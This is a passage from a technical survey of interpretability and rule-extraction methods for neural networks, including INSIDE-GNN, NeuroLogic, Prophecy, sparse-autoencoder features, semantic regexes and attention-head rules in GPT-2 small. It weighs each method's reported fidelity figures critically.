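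Fischer's more recent work includes transformers, but its aim is to find circuits instead of rules. A circuit is a part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out that replacing a few example images with equally good ones can change which circuit a program finds. They therefore run the search many times, deleting a random selection of the examples each time, and keep only the components found in nearly every run.

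When each example has a 90% chance of deletion, this procedure guarantees with high confidence that a component appearing in more than 95% of runs will stay in the circuit after any five examples are added, removed or replaced. Anani and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of image network and on the language model GPT-2. The resulting circuits were smaller, with up to 80% fewer connections on the language tasks at equal or better accuracy.

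ExplaiNN may have the same weakness, because changing a few images could change an early merge and everything that follows from it. Running it on random subsets of the images and counting how often each rule reappears would show which rules are stable.

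## INSIDE-GNN and NeuroLogic: from sets of active units to readable conditions

An ExplaiNN rule refers to units by number, so a reader still has to find out what those units respond to. Fischer and colleagues generated images for this purpose and interpreted them by eye. INSIDE-GNN and NeuroLogic replace that step with a second search for conditions, stated in familiar terms, that hold when the units are active. INSIDE-GNN does this for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, and NeuroLogic does it for many kinds of classifiers, including a transformer.

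### Units that are active at the same node

Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues designed INSIDE-GNN for graph neural networks (*On GNN explanability with activation rules*, 2024). A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds in a molecule. Each layer of the network computes a list of activations for every node from the previous activations of that node and its neighbours. After three layers, a node's activations depend on everything within three steps of it. The same units process every node, just as an image filter applies the same weights at every position.

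The program builds an activation matrix for one layer at a time, with a row for every node of every graph and a column for every unit. As in ExplaiNN's table, an entry is 1 if the activation is above 0. An activation rule then looks like this:

if units 1 and 6 are both active at some node, then class 1.

A graph meets the condition if both units are active at the same node for at least one of its nodes. These rules allow only conjunctions and run from units to a class, whereas ExplaiNN's usually run from a class to units.

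### The toy example: 3.13 bits

The paper explains the scoring with four small graphs (21 nodes in total) and a layer of six units. The network assigns two of the graphs, G₁ and G₂, to class 1. Units 1 and 6 are active together at nodes 1 and 3 of G₁ and at node 2 of G₂, but nowhere in the other two graphs.

To measure how surprising this is, the program keeps a background model, which gives the probability that each unit is active at each node. At first the model uses only the number of active units at each node and the number of nodes at which each unit is active. Many sets of probabilities fit these totals, so the program chooses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions.

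An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. The program adds up the bits for the rule's units, counting only the most surprising node in each graph:

| Node | Probability of unit 1 | Probability of unit 6 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁, node 1 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| G₂, node 2 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| Total | | | 3.13 |

It then divides the total by a description length of 1 + 0.6 × (number of units). For two units this is 2.2, so the score is 3.13 / 2.2 = 1.42. Finally, it subtracts the rule's score on the graphs of the other class, which is zero here. A pattern that is equally informative about both classes therefore scores close to zero.

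(The probabilities in this example seem to be in the wrong columns. Unit 1 is active at five of the 21 nodes, but the probabilities listed for it add up to almost 14. With the matching columns, the rule would carry about 3.8 bits. The method itself is unaffected.)

After choosing the best rule, the program sets the probabilities of the rule's units to 1 at the nodes that trigger it. Since −log₂ 1 is 0, the same rule now carries no information, and rules that mostly repeat it score lower. For example, units 1, 2 and 6 are active together at two nodes of G₁. A rule with these three units would have scored about 1.0 before the update. Afterwards only unit 2 still adds information, and the score falls to 0.3. The program then looks for the next best rule, and continues until it has enough rules or the best remaining score is too low.

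INSIDE-GNN never revisits a rule it has chosen, whereas ExplaiNN can merge earlier rules. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues chose the constants in INSIDE-GNN's description cost, 1 and 0.6, to slightly favor short rules, so the cost is not a number of bits.

The search is exhaustive, but it can skip many combinations of units because it calculates an upper limit on the score a partial combination could reach with more units. If a known rule already scores higher, the search abandons that branch. The full extraction took three minutes on the easiest dataset and 59 hours on the hardest. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues regard the work as a proof of feasibility, not yet a practical tool.

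### How well the activation rules match the network

The researchers trained networks with three layers of 20 units on six datasets. In the artificial dataset BA2, every graph contains either a "house" (a square with a triangular roof) or a ring of five nodes. The other datasets consist of molecules and proteins, with labels such as whether a substance causes mutations. The program kept at most ten rules for each class in each layer.

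To check whether the rules captured the network's behaviour, the researchers counted how many nodes in each graph triggered each rule, then trained a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these counts. The table shows the tree's fidelity to the network on test graphs.

| Dataset | Graphs | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| Aids | 2,000 | 60 | 96% |
| BBBP | 1,640 | 60 | 89% |
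| Mutagen | 4,337 | 60 | 87% |
| Proteins | 1,113 | 29 | 87% |
| DD | 1,168 | 47 | 86% |

These figures are good but need a baseline. On Aids, 80% of the graphs are positive and the network is 99% accurate, so always answering "positive" would match the network's output about 80% of the time. The fidelity figures also measure the tree and the rules together. A single activation rule records only whether some node triggers it, while the tree uses the number of nodes that do. The researchers found that this number can make an otherwise uninformative rule highly informative.

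### Describing the nodes in a second language

So far the rules contain only numbered units. The second stage, which the paper calls redescription, searches another pattern language for a condition that picks out the same nodes.

One language uses measurable properties of a node, such as how many neighbours it has and how many triangles it belongs to, along with sums and averages over its neighbours. Conditions restrict these properties to intervals. The program ranks the conditions by weighted relative accuracy:

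(share of nodes that meet the condition) × (share of those that trigger the rule − share of all nodes that trigger it).

If half of all nodes trigger the rule, a perfect condition scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. On BA2, one activation rule with six units held in 474 of the graphs that the network classified as houses and in only 16 of those it classified as rings. The best description of its nodes scored 0.24. It requires a node to have exactly two neighbours, which are not connected to each other, and to be next to exactly one triangle that does not include it. This describes a bottom corner of the house, whose upper neighbour is part of the roof. So the network recognises a house partly by its bottom corners, which a list of six unit numbers would not show.

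For molecules, the researchers used subgraphs as the second language. The program collects the surroundings of the nodes that trigger a rule and searches for a fragment common in those surroundings but rare in molecules without such nodes. On Mutagen, it found a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens, a nitrogen with two oxygens, and a group of six carbons. All three are parts of structures that chemists already associate with toxicity.

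Several activation rules received the same fragment. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the network may contain redundant units, the rules may be centred on different atoms of the same fragment, or subgraphs may be too coarse to express how the rules differ, in which case the translation has lost information.

### What "up to 200%" refers to

The paper's abstract reports "up to 200% improvement in fidelity" over earlier methods such as GNNExplainer, which mark a part of a single graph as responsible for the network's answer. Fidelity here is the share of graphs for which the answer changes when the marked part is removed, not the agreement between rules and network.

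This test requires each activation rule to mark part of the graph too. The simplest version marks the nodes that trigger the rule and the edges next to them. On Mutagen, removing these nodes and edges changed the network's answer for 83% of the graphs, compared with 40% for the best competitor. Across the six datasets, the best version of INSIDE-GNN scored between 1.7 and 3.2 times as high as the best competitor, so the largest improvement is indeed a little over 200%.

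The comparison favors INSIDE-GNN because, for each graph, the researchers used whichever rule gave the highest score, a choice the competitors did not have. The methods also removed different amounts. On Mutagen, the version that scored 83% removed about 27% of each graph, while its competitor was limited to ten edges. When INSIDE-GNN was also limited to ten edges, it scored 60% against the competitor's 40%. On BA2, some versions removed about 99% of the graph or more, so their scores are weak evidence of which part matters.

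The opposite test keeps the marked part and removes everything else. A good explanation should then leave the network's answer unchanged, and GNNExplainer did much better than INSIDE-GNN. On Aids, the answer changed for 1% of the graphs with GNNExplainer and for 81% with INSIDE-GNN. The part an activation rule marks is therefore often necessary for the network's answer but seldom sufficient. The researchers attribute this to using one rule at a time.

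### NeuroLogic: predicates from any layer

NeuroLogic also begins with units that go with a class, but it chooses a separate cut-off for each unit instead of using zero. For a given unit, class and cut-off t, it calculates the purity:

purity = (share of the class with activation at or above t) + (share of all other inputs with activation below t).

If 80% of joyful messages reach the cut-off and 90% of the other messages stay below it, the purity is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. A perfect unit has a purity of 2, and a useless one has a purity near 1. The program tries the possible cut-offs for each unit, keeps the best one, and selects the units with the highest purity for each class. Each selected unit becomes a predicate, a statement that is true when the activation reaches the cut-off and false otherwise.

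To build rules, the program records which predicates are true for each example of a class. With four predicates, five examples might give the patterns 1111, 1110, 1110, 1101 and 1101. Each distinct pattern becomes a conjunction, and "or" joins the conjunctions:

if (p₁ and p₂ and p₃ and p₄) or (p₁ and p₂ and p₃ and not p₄) or (p₁ and p₂ and not p₃ and p₄), then the class is c.

Fifteen predicates allow up to 32,768 patterns, and many of the differences between them are noise. A decision tree therefore condenses the list into fewer, shorter conjunctions.

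The last stage, grounding, translates each predicate into terms of the input. For tabular data, a decision tree learns to predict from the inputs whether the predicate is true. *NEUROLOGIC* also describes a richer language that includes sums and non-linear functions of the inputs, and lets users supply their own translation method.

NeuroLogic avoids DeepRED's layer-by-layer substitution because it needs the activations of only one layer. It does not depend on how the network computed them, so it is not restricted to a particular architecture. However, it does not show how one layer builds on another, and each grounding must relate the chosen layer to the input in a single step. Unlike ECLAIRE, NeuroLogic translates each predicate separately. Writing a conjunction in terms of the inputs therefore still requires combining the translations, which can multiply the number of rules, as in DeepRED.

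### Results on tables and tweets

The paper compares NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE and CGXplain, a 2023 method based on linear programs. The table gives fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Task | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (4) | 90.3% (11) |
| Breast cancer, hormone receptors | 94.7% (48) | 94.7% (6) | 92.7% (6) |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5) | 92.0% (4) |
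| MAGIC | 87.4% (392) | 91.5% (7) | 90.8% (6) |

NeuroLogic was faster than CGXplain and ECLAIRE on all four tasks. On MAGIC, it took 17 seconds, while CGXplain took 45 seconds and ECLAIRE took four minutes. Its fidelity was the highest only on the tissue-type task, where 91% of the patients belong to one class. Always predicting that class would be slightly more accurate than any of the three rule sets.

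The paper also claims much shorter rules, with an average length of 3.6 on MAGIC against 1,513 for ECLAIRE. The 1,513 figure can hardly be an average, because ECLAIRE's 392 rules have about four terms each, or roughly 1,500 in total. Dividing the totals by the number of rules gives 3.9 terms per rule for ECLAIRE and 1.6 for CGXplain, so NeuroLogic's advantage over ECLAIRE comes from having fewer rules rather than shorter ones.

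The more ambitious test used DistilBERT, a transformer with six layers and about 66 million parameters, to classify tweets as expressing anger, joy, optimism or sadness. Rules built from the first layer classified 39% of the test tweets correctly, and rules from the fifth layer 79%. Rules from the last layer reached 80.58%, compared with 80.59% for the transformer itself. These last-layer rules contain 114 conjunctions with about five predicates each.

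This result is less striking than it looks. The paper does not report fidelity for the transformer, and the rules' predictions could differ from the transformer's on up to 39% of the tweets. The last layer also comes just before the output, and training pushes its units to separate the four emotions, so it would be surprising if a decision tree could not predict the emotion from them.

The hardest step is linking these predicates to words. NeuroLogic masks one word at a time and links a predicate to a word if masking that word switches the predicate from true to false. It also records the word's position, such as "at the end" or "after the verb". In the first two layers, the main rule for sadness depended mostly on words like "the", "of" and "i", but in the last layer it depended on "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

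When used to identify sad tweets, the resulting words had an F1 score of 0.499. F1 combines the share of sad tweets found with the share of selected tweets that are sad, and a perfect score is 1. The score beat the 0.297 of EmoLex, a standard dictionary of emotional words, but it is still low. The paper gives no F1 score for the rules before grounding, but they were right for about 80% of all tweets, so grounding them in words probably lost much of their accuracy.

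Masking can show that a word is necessary for a predicate to be true in a particular tweet, but not that it is sufficient. For example, "sad" may not make the predicate true in "not sad any more". Some links also rest on very little evidence. The purest predicate for joy in the last layer is linked to "laughter" by two switches and to "hilarious" by only one. Because the ranking gives extra weight to rare words, a word that caused a switch in its only appearance can rank near the top.

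### Prophecy: proving what an activation rule implies

INSIDE-GNN and NeuroLogic test their rules on examples. Prophecy can go further and try to prove that a condition on hidden units guarantees a property of the output. The idea comes from Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, who illustrate it with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units and no biases:

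- a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- b₁ = ReLU(0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂) and b₂ = ReLU(−0.5a₁ + 0.1a₂)
- score of class 1 = b₁ − b₂, and score of class 2 = b₂ − b₁.

The rule "if b₁ is on and b₂ is off, then class 1" is correct for every possible input. When the condition holds, the scores are b₁ and −b₁, and b₁ is positive, so class 1 always has the higher score.

This rule can also be translated exactly into conditions on the inputs. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the network computes a linear function of its inputs, so each combination of on and off units corresponds to a region with straight edges. In this example, the condition on b₁ and b₂ holds in two such regions, one where x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and one where x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 3x₁ > 7x₂. But the number of regions can double with every additional unit in the earlier layers, so the exact translation of a rule from a large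 network would be far too long to read.

In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) turned the idea into a tool. For each example, it records the activations in one layer and whether the output has the desired property. It then trains a decision tree to predict the property from the activations, and every path with no exceptions becomes a rule. To prove a rule for the digit 5, for example, the tool makes nine queries to a solver called Marabou, one for each other digit. Each query checks whether any input meets the rule's condition but gives the other digit a higher score. If the solver shows that no such input exists, that part of the proof is complete, and any input it finds is a counterexample.

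Prophecy tries to prove the rule only for images in a box around the training images that follow it, where every pixel and every activation stays between its lowest and highest values among those training images. If the proof fails or takes too long, the tool shrinks the box, if necessary to a single image, for which the proof is certain to succeed but shows little.

In the published example, a rule for the digit 5 covered 4,332 training images, and the solver proved it in 15 seconds. But this rule concerns the ten-unit last layer, so the solver had to reason about almost none of the network. A rule for the digit 2 used the previous layer, which has 32 units. After 20 minutes, the solver had excluded six of the nine other digits and run out of time on the remaining three.

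For large models, Gopinath and colleagues use statistics instead of proof. They applied Prophecy to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to find when it confuses cars and trucks. The main rule for correct answers had no exceptions on the training images, but on test images 67% of the answers it covered were correct. The reported percentages imply a test set with 100 correct and 49 wrong answers, so a random selection would also have been correct about 67% of the time, though Gopinath and colleagues consider the rules promising. The layer had 263,168 activations per image and there were only about 350 training images, so a rule could easily fit by chance.

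### Is the readable version as faithful as the activation rule?

Both stages can introduce errors, and a fidelity figure from the first doesn't measure those from the second. If an activation rule matches the network in 90% of cases, and its readable version matches the activation rule in 90%, the readable version may match the network in as few as 80%.

Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, who also developed INSIDE-GNN, measured part of this loss in *What Does My GNN Really Capture?* (2022). Their method, DISCERN, represents each activation rule with a small graph, adding one edge at a time to find a realistic graph that makes the rule's units strongly active. They then repeated the removal test, this time measuring how far the network's probability for its original answer fell. On Mutagen, the average fall was 0.58 when they removed the nodes that triggered an activation rule and 0.31 when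 they used DISCERN's graphs instead. On Aids, it was 0.18 and 0.03.

Some of this gap arises because they chose the activation rules only for a large fall, but chose the graphs to balance both tests. When they kept only the marked part, the readable graphs did better than the activation rules, and on Aids the probability fell by 0.08 instead of 0.77. The translation therefore seems to change what a rule captures, not just make it less precise.

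A second measurement casts doubt on the fragments that INSIDE-GNN finds by searching real molecules. The researchers ran such fragments through the network and measured how far their activations were from the rule's pattern of ones and zeros. On Mutagen, the average distance was 4.17, about the same as for randomly generated graphs (4.13) and larger than for DISCERN's graphs (3.39). The familiar toxic fragments may therefore show where a rule's units tend to be active without being enough to activate them. However, the measure has a flaw, because activity in units that the rule leaves open also adds to the distance.

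NeuroLogic has its own weakness when it translates predicates for tabular data. It trains each predicate's decision tree only on examples of the predicate's own class. A good predicate is true for nearly all of them, so the tree has few examples where the predicate is false. It also has none from the other classes, which the finished rule has to exclude. The translation could therefore be accurate on the tree's training examples but much too broad elsewhere.

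The obvious remedy is to score the final, readable rules. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this data-grounded fidelity in *LogicXGNN*, a paper from the group behind NeuroLogic. They found that GraphTrail, an earlier method for graph networks, reported 66% fidelity on a dataset of mutagenic molecules before its rules were translated into readable form. But none of the subgraphs it showed to users was chemically valid or occurred in the data.

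In LogicXGNN, each predicate combines the on/off states of units with the exact shape of a node's surroundings, so half of the condition is readable from the start. In an example with five small graphs, the final rule was that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours. Geng and colleagues report that their method improves data-grounded fidelity by more than 20% on average. The predicates are harder to read for real molecules. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025), which proposes a competing method, points out that on the mutagenic molecules each predicate comes with several example subgraphs instead of one clear concept, so the reader has to work out what the subgraphs have in common.

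## Semantic regexes and attention rules: pattern languages for language-model features

INSIDE-GNN and NeuroLogic first find units associated with a class, then look for readable conditions that match them. The earlier *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) skips the first step. It takes each unit in a network and searches for a logical formula that holds where that unit is active. Researchers have since built similar pattern languages for the features of language models.

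### Formulas over labelled concepts

Mu and Andreas's main example is a network that recognises scenes in photographs. Its last layer of image filters has 512 filters, which they call units. For each one, the program marks the pixels where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5%. It compares these pixels with labels that people had drawn on the same photographs, covering 1,105 concepts such as "water", "flower" and "blue". The score is the overlap between the two sets of pixels:

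overlap = (pixels that both the unit and the formula mark) / (pixels that at least one of them marks).

This measure, also called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if no pixel is in both sets. The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten formulas with the highest overlap. It extends each of them with another concept, using "and", "or" and "not", and again keeps the best ten, until the formulas reach a maximum length. For unit 483, the formula improves as follows:

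| Formula | Overlap |
|---|---|
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water or river | 0.15 |
| (water or river) and not blue | 0.16 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.13 for the last formula, without explaining the difference.)

The "not blue" condition adds little to the score, but it affects the network's answer. Unit 483 makes the answer "swimming hole" more likely. When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the network's answer changed to "grotto".

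An overlap of 0.16 is still low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share 28% of their pixels. The average over all units rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Overlap is low partly because the formulas can use only concepts labelled in the dataset. Unit 102 seems to detect vertical rails, but there is no label for those, so the unit's formula is "cradle or autobus or fire escape".

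Keeping only ten formulas at each step can also discard a partial formula that would have led to the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) avoid this in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* by estimating how high each partial formula could still score and skipping those that cannot lead to the best one, much as INSIDE-GNN does. They found that where concepts overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best available.

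Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the formulas often revealed shortcuts. One unit was active mainly when the second sentence contained "nobody", and pushed the network towards the answer "contradiction". Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" was enough to produce that answer. In this network, the better a formula fitted a unit, the less accurate the network tended to be when that unit was active.

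### From units to features

Single units in large language models are often hard to describe. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for units in GPT-2 XL. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the units had little or no causal effect on the concepts the descriptions named. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has directions, so one unit often takes part in several unrelated features (Liu and Deng, 2026, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*).

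To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations x of one layer. It works in two steps:

- z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)
- x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a much longer list z, and the decoder uses z to compute x̂, an approximation of x. For GPT-2 small, one widely used autoencoder turns 768 activations into 24,576 numbers. σ and the training make nearly all of these numbers zero for any given token. Each position in z is a feature. The number at that position is the feature's activation, and the matching row of W_dec is the direction the feature adds to the layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applies the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, calls the result an approximate decomposition because x̂ never equals x exactly.

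Training a sparse autoencoder a second time may give different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models in which a single direction accounts for up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer. Each training run reconstructed that direction from a different set of features. Of the 50 most important features in one run, an average of 47 had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When the dominant direction was removed before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match in the affected models. Without such a correction, a rule about an important feature may reflect chance in the autoencoder's training as much as it reflects the language model.

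### The language of semantic regexes

Researchers usually work out what a feature responds to by giving a language model some texts in which the feature is active and asking for a description in ordinary English. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) keeps this method but replaces English with a small formal language modelled on regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text.

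| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | an exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
| Lexeme | any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | anything in a category | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |
| Context | a pattern, but only in texts on a given topic | with the topic "politics", `[:field color:]` matches "Green Party" but not "green apple" |
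| Sequence | one pattern directly followed by another | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` |
| Alternation | either of two patterns | "and" or "or" |
| Optional | a pattern that may be missing | "a rose" and "a red rose" |

Symbols, lexemes and fields are the primitives, and the other four elements are modifiers that refine or combine them. Boggust and colleagues looked through thousands of features and added an element when a recurring pattern required it.

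In the terms used for other methods, a semantic regex is the condition of a rule whose conclusion is "this feature is active". Only some of the language is strictly formal. A simple program can check whether a text contains a symbol, but deciding whether "teal" belongs to the field "color" or whether a text is about politics takes judgement.

### Translating and scoring a feature

To describe a feature, the program selects ten texts of up to 32 tokens in which the feature is highly active and highlights the tokens where the activation exceeds 30% of the feature's maximum. GPT-4o-mini receives these texts with a definition of the language and four worked examples, and writes a short explanation followed by a semantic regex.

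The conference slides of Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2026) show a feature that is active on "covered" in "journalists who covered the story" and on "covering" in "journalists covering the famine" and "channel was covering the issue". The exact string varies, so a symbol would be too narrow. All three are forms of "cover", which suggests a lexeme. But that lexeme would also match "she covered the pot", and all the texts concern journalism, so the description needs a context:

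`@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])`

The English description of the same feature is about twenty words long and adds that the verbs often occur "in a critical context", a claim that the three texts hardly support.

A second call to GPT-4o-mini then judges the description. Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two established ways of writing English descriptions, one based on 20 activating texts and the other on five. The table shows average scores for GPT-2 small across 100 features per layer.

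| Score | What it measures | Regex | English, 20 texts | English, 5 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | whether texts written from the description activate the feature | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Detection | whether the judge can tell activating texts from random ones | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | the same for the highlighted tokens | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | whether texts that fit the description have higher activations | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
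| Purity | whether the texts that fit are mostly activating ones | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Faithfulness | whether the description fits what the model writes when the feature is strengthened | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The scores support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as English descriptions. Across two sets of features from the model Gemma-2-2B, the regexes have a lower average score than the 20-text method in 17 of 18 comparisons. They pass a statistical test for being at most 5% worse in five of the 18, three of them on clarity. They beat the five-text method on most scores, but not on purity.

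The simpler language does seem to lose some accuracy. GPT-4o-mini might have misread a language it had only just learned, unfairly lowering the regexes' scores, but the gap in purity only fell from 0.13 to 0.12 when Boggust and colleagues repeated part of the test with the stronger GPT-4o.

The regexes are shorter than the English descriptions, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for English descriptions from 20 texts and 55 for those from five. They are also more consistent. When the program described the same feature repeatedly from different samples of texts, two regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the five-text method and never for the 20-text method. Exact matching favours a language with few ways to express the same thing, since two English paraphrases count as different. But having few ways to express the same thing is also useful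 in practice. If two features in different layers both have the description `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, a program can find the duplicate without interpreting the description.

The fixed elements allow comparisons between whole layers. Boggust and colleagues described 1,000 features per layer and counted the parts of each regex. In early layers, many descriptions consist of a single primitive. Descriptions in later layers have more parts, with fewer lexemes and more fields, which suggests that the features there respond to more abstract patterns. But a regex can also be long because its feature responds to several unrelated things. The explainer then tends to write an incoherent list of alternatives, which also counts as complexity.

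In a study with 24 AI experts, people read a description of a feature, then wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. On nine of twelve features, they did at least as well with regexes as with English descriptions. One English description added that the phrase "expected to" indicates anticipation, so a participant thought that merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature, but it did so strongly. The regex `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` does not suggest that restriction. The regex `[:field days of the week:]` was so brief that people wrote single words like "Monday", although the feature responds strongly only to days within sentences. The study used only features for which both descriptions were accurate, so it compares how well people understand the descriptions, not how often the descriptions are right.

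### What an attention head computes

A semantic regex summarises texts but doesn't show how the model calculates the feature. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) derives its rules from the weights instead. It studies attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

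Let xᵢ be the activations at position i. At the current position t, a head takes a weighted average over all positions up to t:

yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ W_V xᵢ

The weight aₜᵢ is the attention that position t pays to position i. It depends on a score that compares the two positions:

sₜᵢ = (W_Q xₜ) · (W_K xᵢ), and aₜᵢ = exp(sₜᵢ) / (sum of exp(sₜₙ) over all positions n up to t)

The attention weights always add up to 1. Now suppose that one sparse autoencoder has split the head's input into features and another has done the same for its output. Each xᵢ is then roughly a sum of input features, Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) dₖ, where fₖ is the activation of feature k and dₖ its direction. Putting this sum into the score gives

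sₜᵢ = Σ over q and k of f_q(xₜ) × fₖ(xᵢ) × A(q, k), with A(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K dₖ).

Here q is a query feature, active at the current token, and k is a key feature, active at the token that receives attention. A(q, k) measures how strongly q directs attention to k. For an output feature with encoder direction u, the total before σ, leaving out the bias, is

Σᵢ aₜᵢ × Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) × V(k), with V(k) = (W_V dₖ) · u.

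V(k) measures how much k raises or lowers the output feature once k receives attention. A and V depend only on the weights of the model and the autoencoders, so a program can calculate them without running the model on any text. Most earlier work on feature circuits took the attention pattern in a given prompt as fixed, whereas this approach tries to explain it.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

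If A(q, k) and V(k) are both positive, the pair raises the output feature's activation. This gives a skip-gram rule in which the output feature is active if q is active now and k is active at some position up to the current one. Friedman and colleagues found an output feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small whose strongest pair is "If" as the key and "then" as the query. The rule "if 'If' … 'then'" explains the feature's activation on texts such as "If that's his attitude, then", however many words separate the two.

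An absence rule describes what stops a feature from becoming active. Another first-layer feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also occurs, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature's activation falls. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose exp(s) is 4 for "://", 8 for "twitter" and 1 for each of four other tokens, and V is 1 for "://", −0.1 for "twitter" and 0 for the rest.

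| Earlier text contains | Attention to "://" | Attention to "twitter" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "://" | 4/8 = 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| "://" and "twitter" | 4/16 = 0.25 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 |

If the output feature needs a total above 0.3, it is active only in the first text. The attention that "://" loses accounts for 0.25 of the 0.30 drop. It probably also accounts for most of the drop in the real feature, where V is 0.119 for "://" and only −0.007 for "twitter".

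Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. With the same numbers, one copy of a word with exp(s) = 4 receives half of the attention, two copies together receive 8/12 (about 0.67), and three receive 0.75. A feature that needs a total above 0.6 would become active at the second copy. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. A counting rule can also compare how often two words occur. If each copy of either word receives the same attention and the words have V scores of +1 and −1, the total is positive exactly when the first word occurs more often.

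The paper introduces the rules with examples whose output is a word. In one, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", unless the city is Montreal. The rules extracted in the experiments have a numbered feature as their output, so a reader still has to find out what that feature does. Their conditions refer to recognisable tokens in the first layer, but in later layers they refer to features that also need descriptions. Substitution could replace these features with rules about the previous layer, but Friedman and colleagues expect a growing list of increasingly complex rules, as in DeepRED. Substitution would also leave out the feed-forward layers between the attention layers.

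### Choosing among 600 million pairs

With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 604 million query-key pairs. The program first selects the 100 key features with the highest V, then finds, for each one, the 100 query features with the highest A. This leaves 10,000 pairs, which it ranks in one of two ways.

Ranking by weight sorts the pairs by A(q, k) × V(k) and needs no text. To rank by gradient, the program multiplies each A(q, k) by an extra number m, set to 1. It then runs training texts through the head and calculates how much a small change in m would change the output feature. Pairs with a larger average effect rank higher.

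The two rankings can differ greatly, because a pair whose features never occur together has no effect on any text, whatever its weights. For the "If … then" feature, the highest-scoring pairs include "Both" followed by the fragment "én", which few English texts would contain. Ranking by gradients would place such a pair lower.

Both rankings start from the same initial selection, which assumes that key features with high V also attract attention. Friedman and colleagues describe a case where this fails, in which a feature might be active whenever the previous token is an adjective. Attention would then go to a token because of its position, even though what that token contributes depends on its meaning.

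### Tests on GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and sampled 100 features per head. For each feature, they collected the texts with the highest activations and an equal number of random texts in which the feature was inactive. According to the main text, they collected 100 of each kind and split them into two parts, but according to the appendix, they collected 150 and split them into three. Either way, the final test has 50 active and 50 inactive cases per feature.

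The test predicts that a feature is active if any of its best skip-gram rules applies. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of active cases that the rules catch. More rules gave a better match, and the paper reports that about 100 are enough to describe most features well. Ranking rules by gradient reached higher recall with fewer rules, but with lower precision. Features in later layers needed more rules and were matched less well.

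The balanced test makes precision look better than it would be in ordinary text. Suppose a set of rules matches 90% of active cases and 5% of inactive ones. With equal numbers of each, its precision is 95%. If the feature is active at only one token in a thousand, precision falls below 2%, because nearly all the tokens the rules match are inactive. The random texts are also easy to reject because, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, they seldom resemble the active texts. The test therefore rarely penalises rules that are too broad. A list of 100 alternatives is likely to be broad, and it ignores exceptions like "twitter". The result shows that the pairs are relevant to a feature, but it is weak evidence that they predict when the feature is active.

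### How common absence rules are

To find absence rules, the program takes the strongest skip-gram pair of each output feature. It then looks for a distractor, another key feature that attracts more attention from the same query and has a negative V. The paper gives several figures, which count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| over a fourth | first-layer features with an absence rule |
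| over a third | first-layer skip-gram features with at least one distractor |
| a majority | skip-gram features with a distractor, apparently across all layers |
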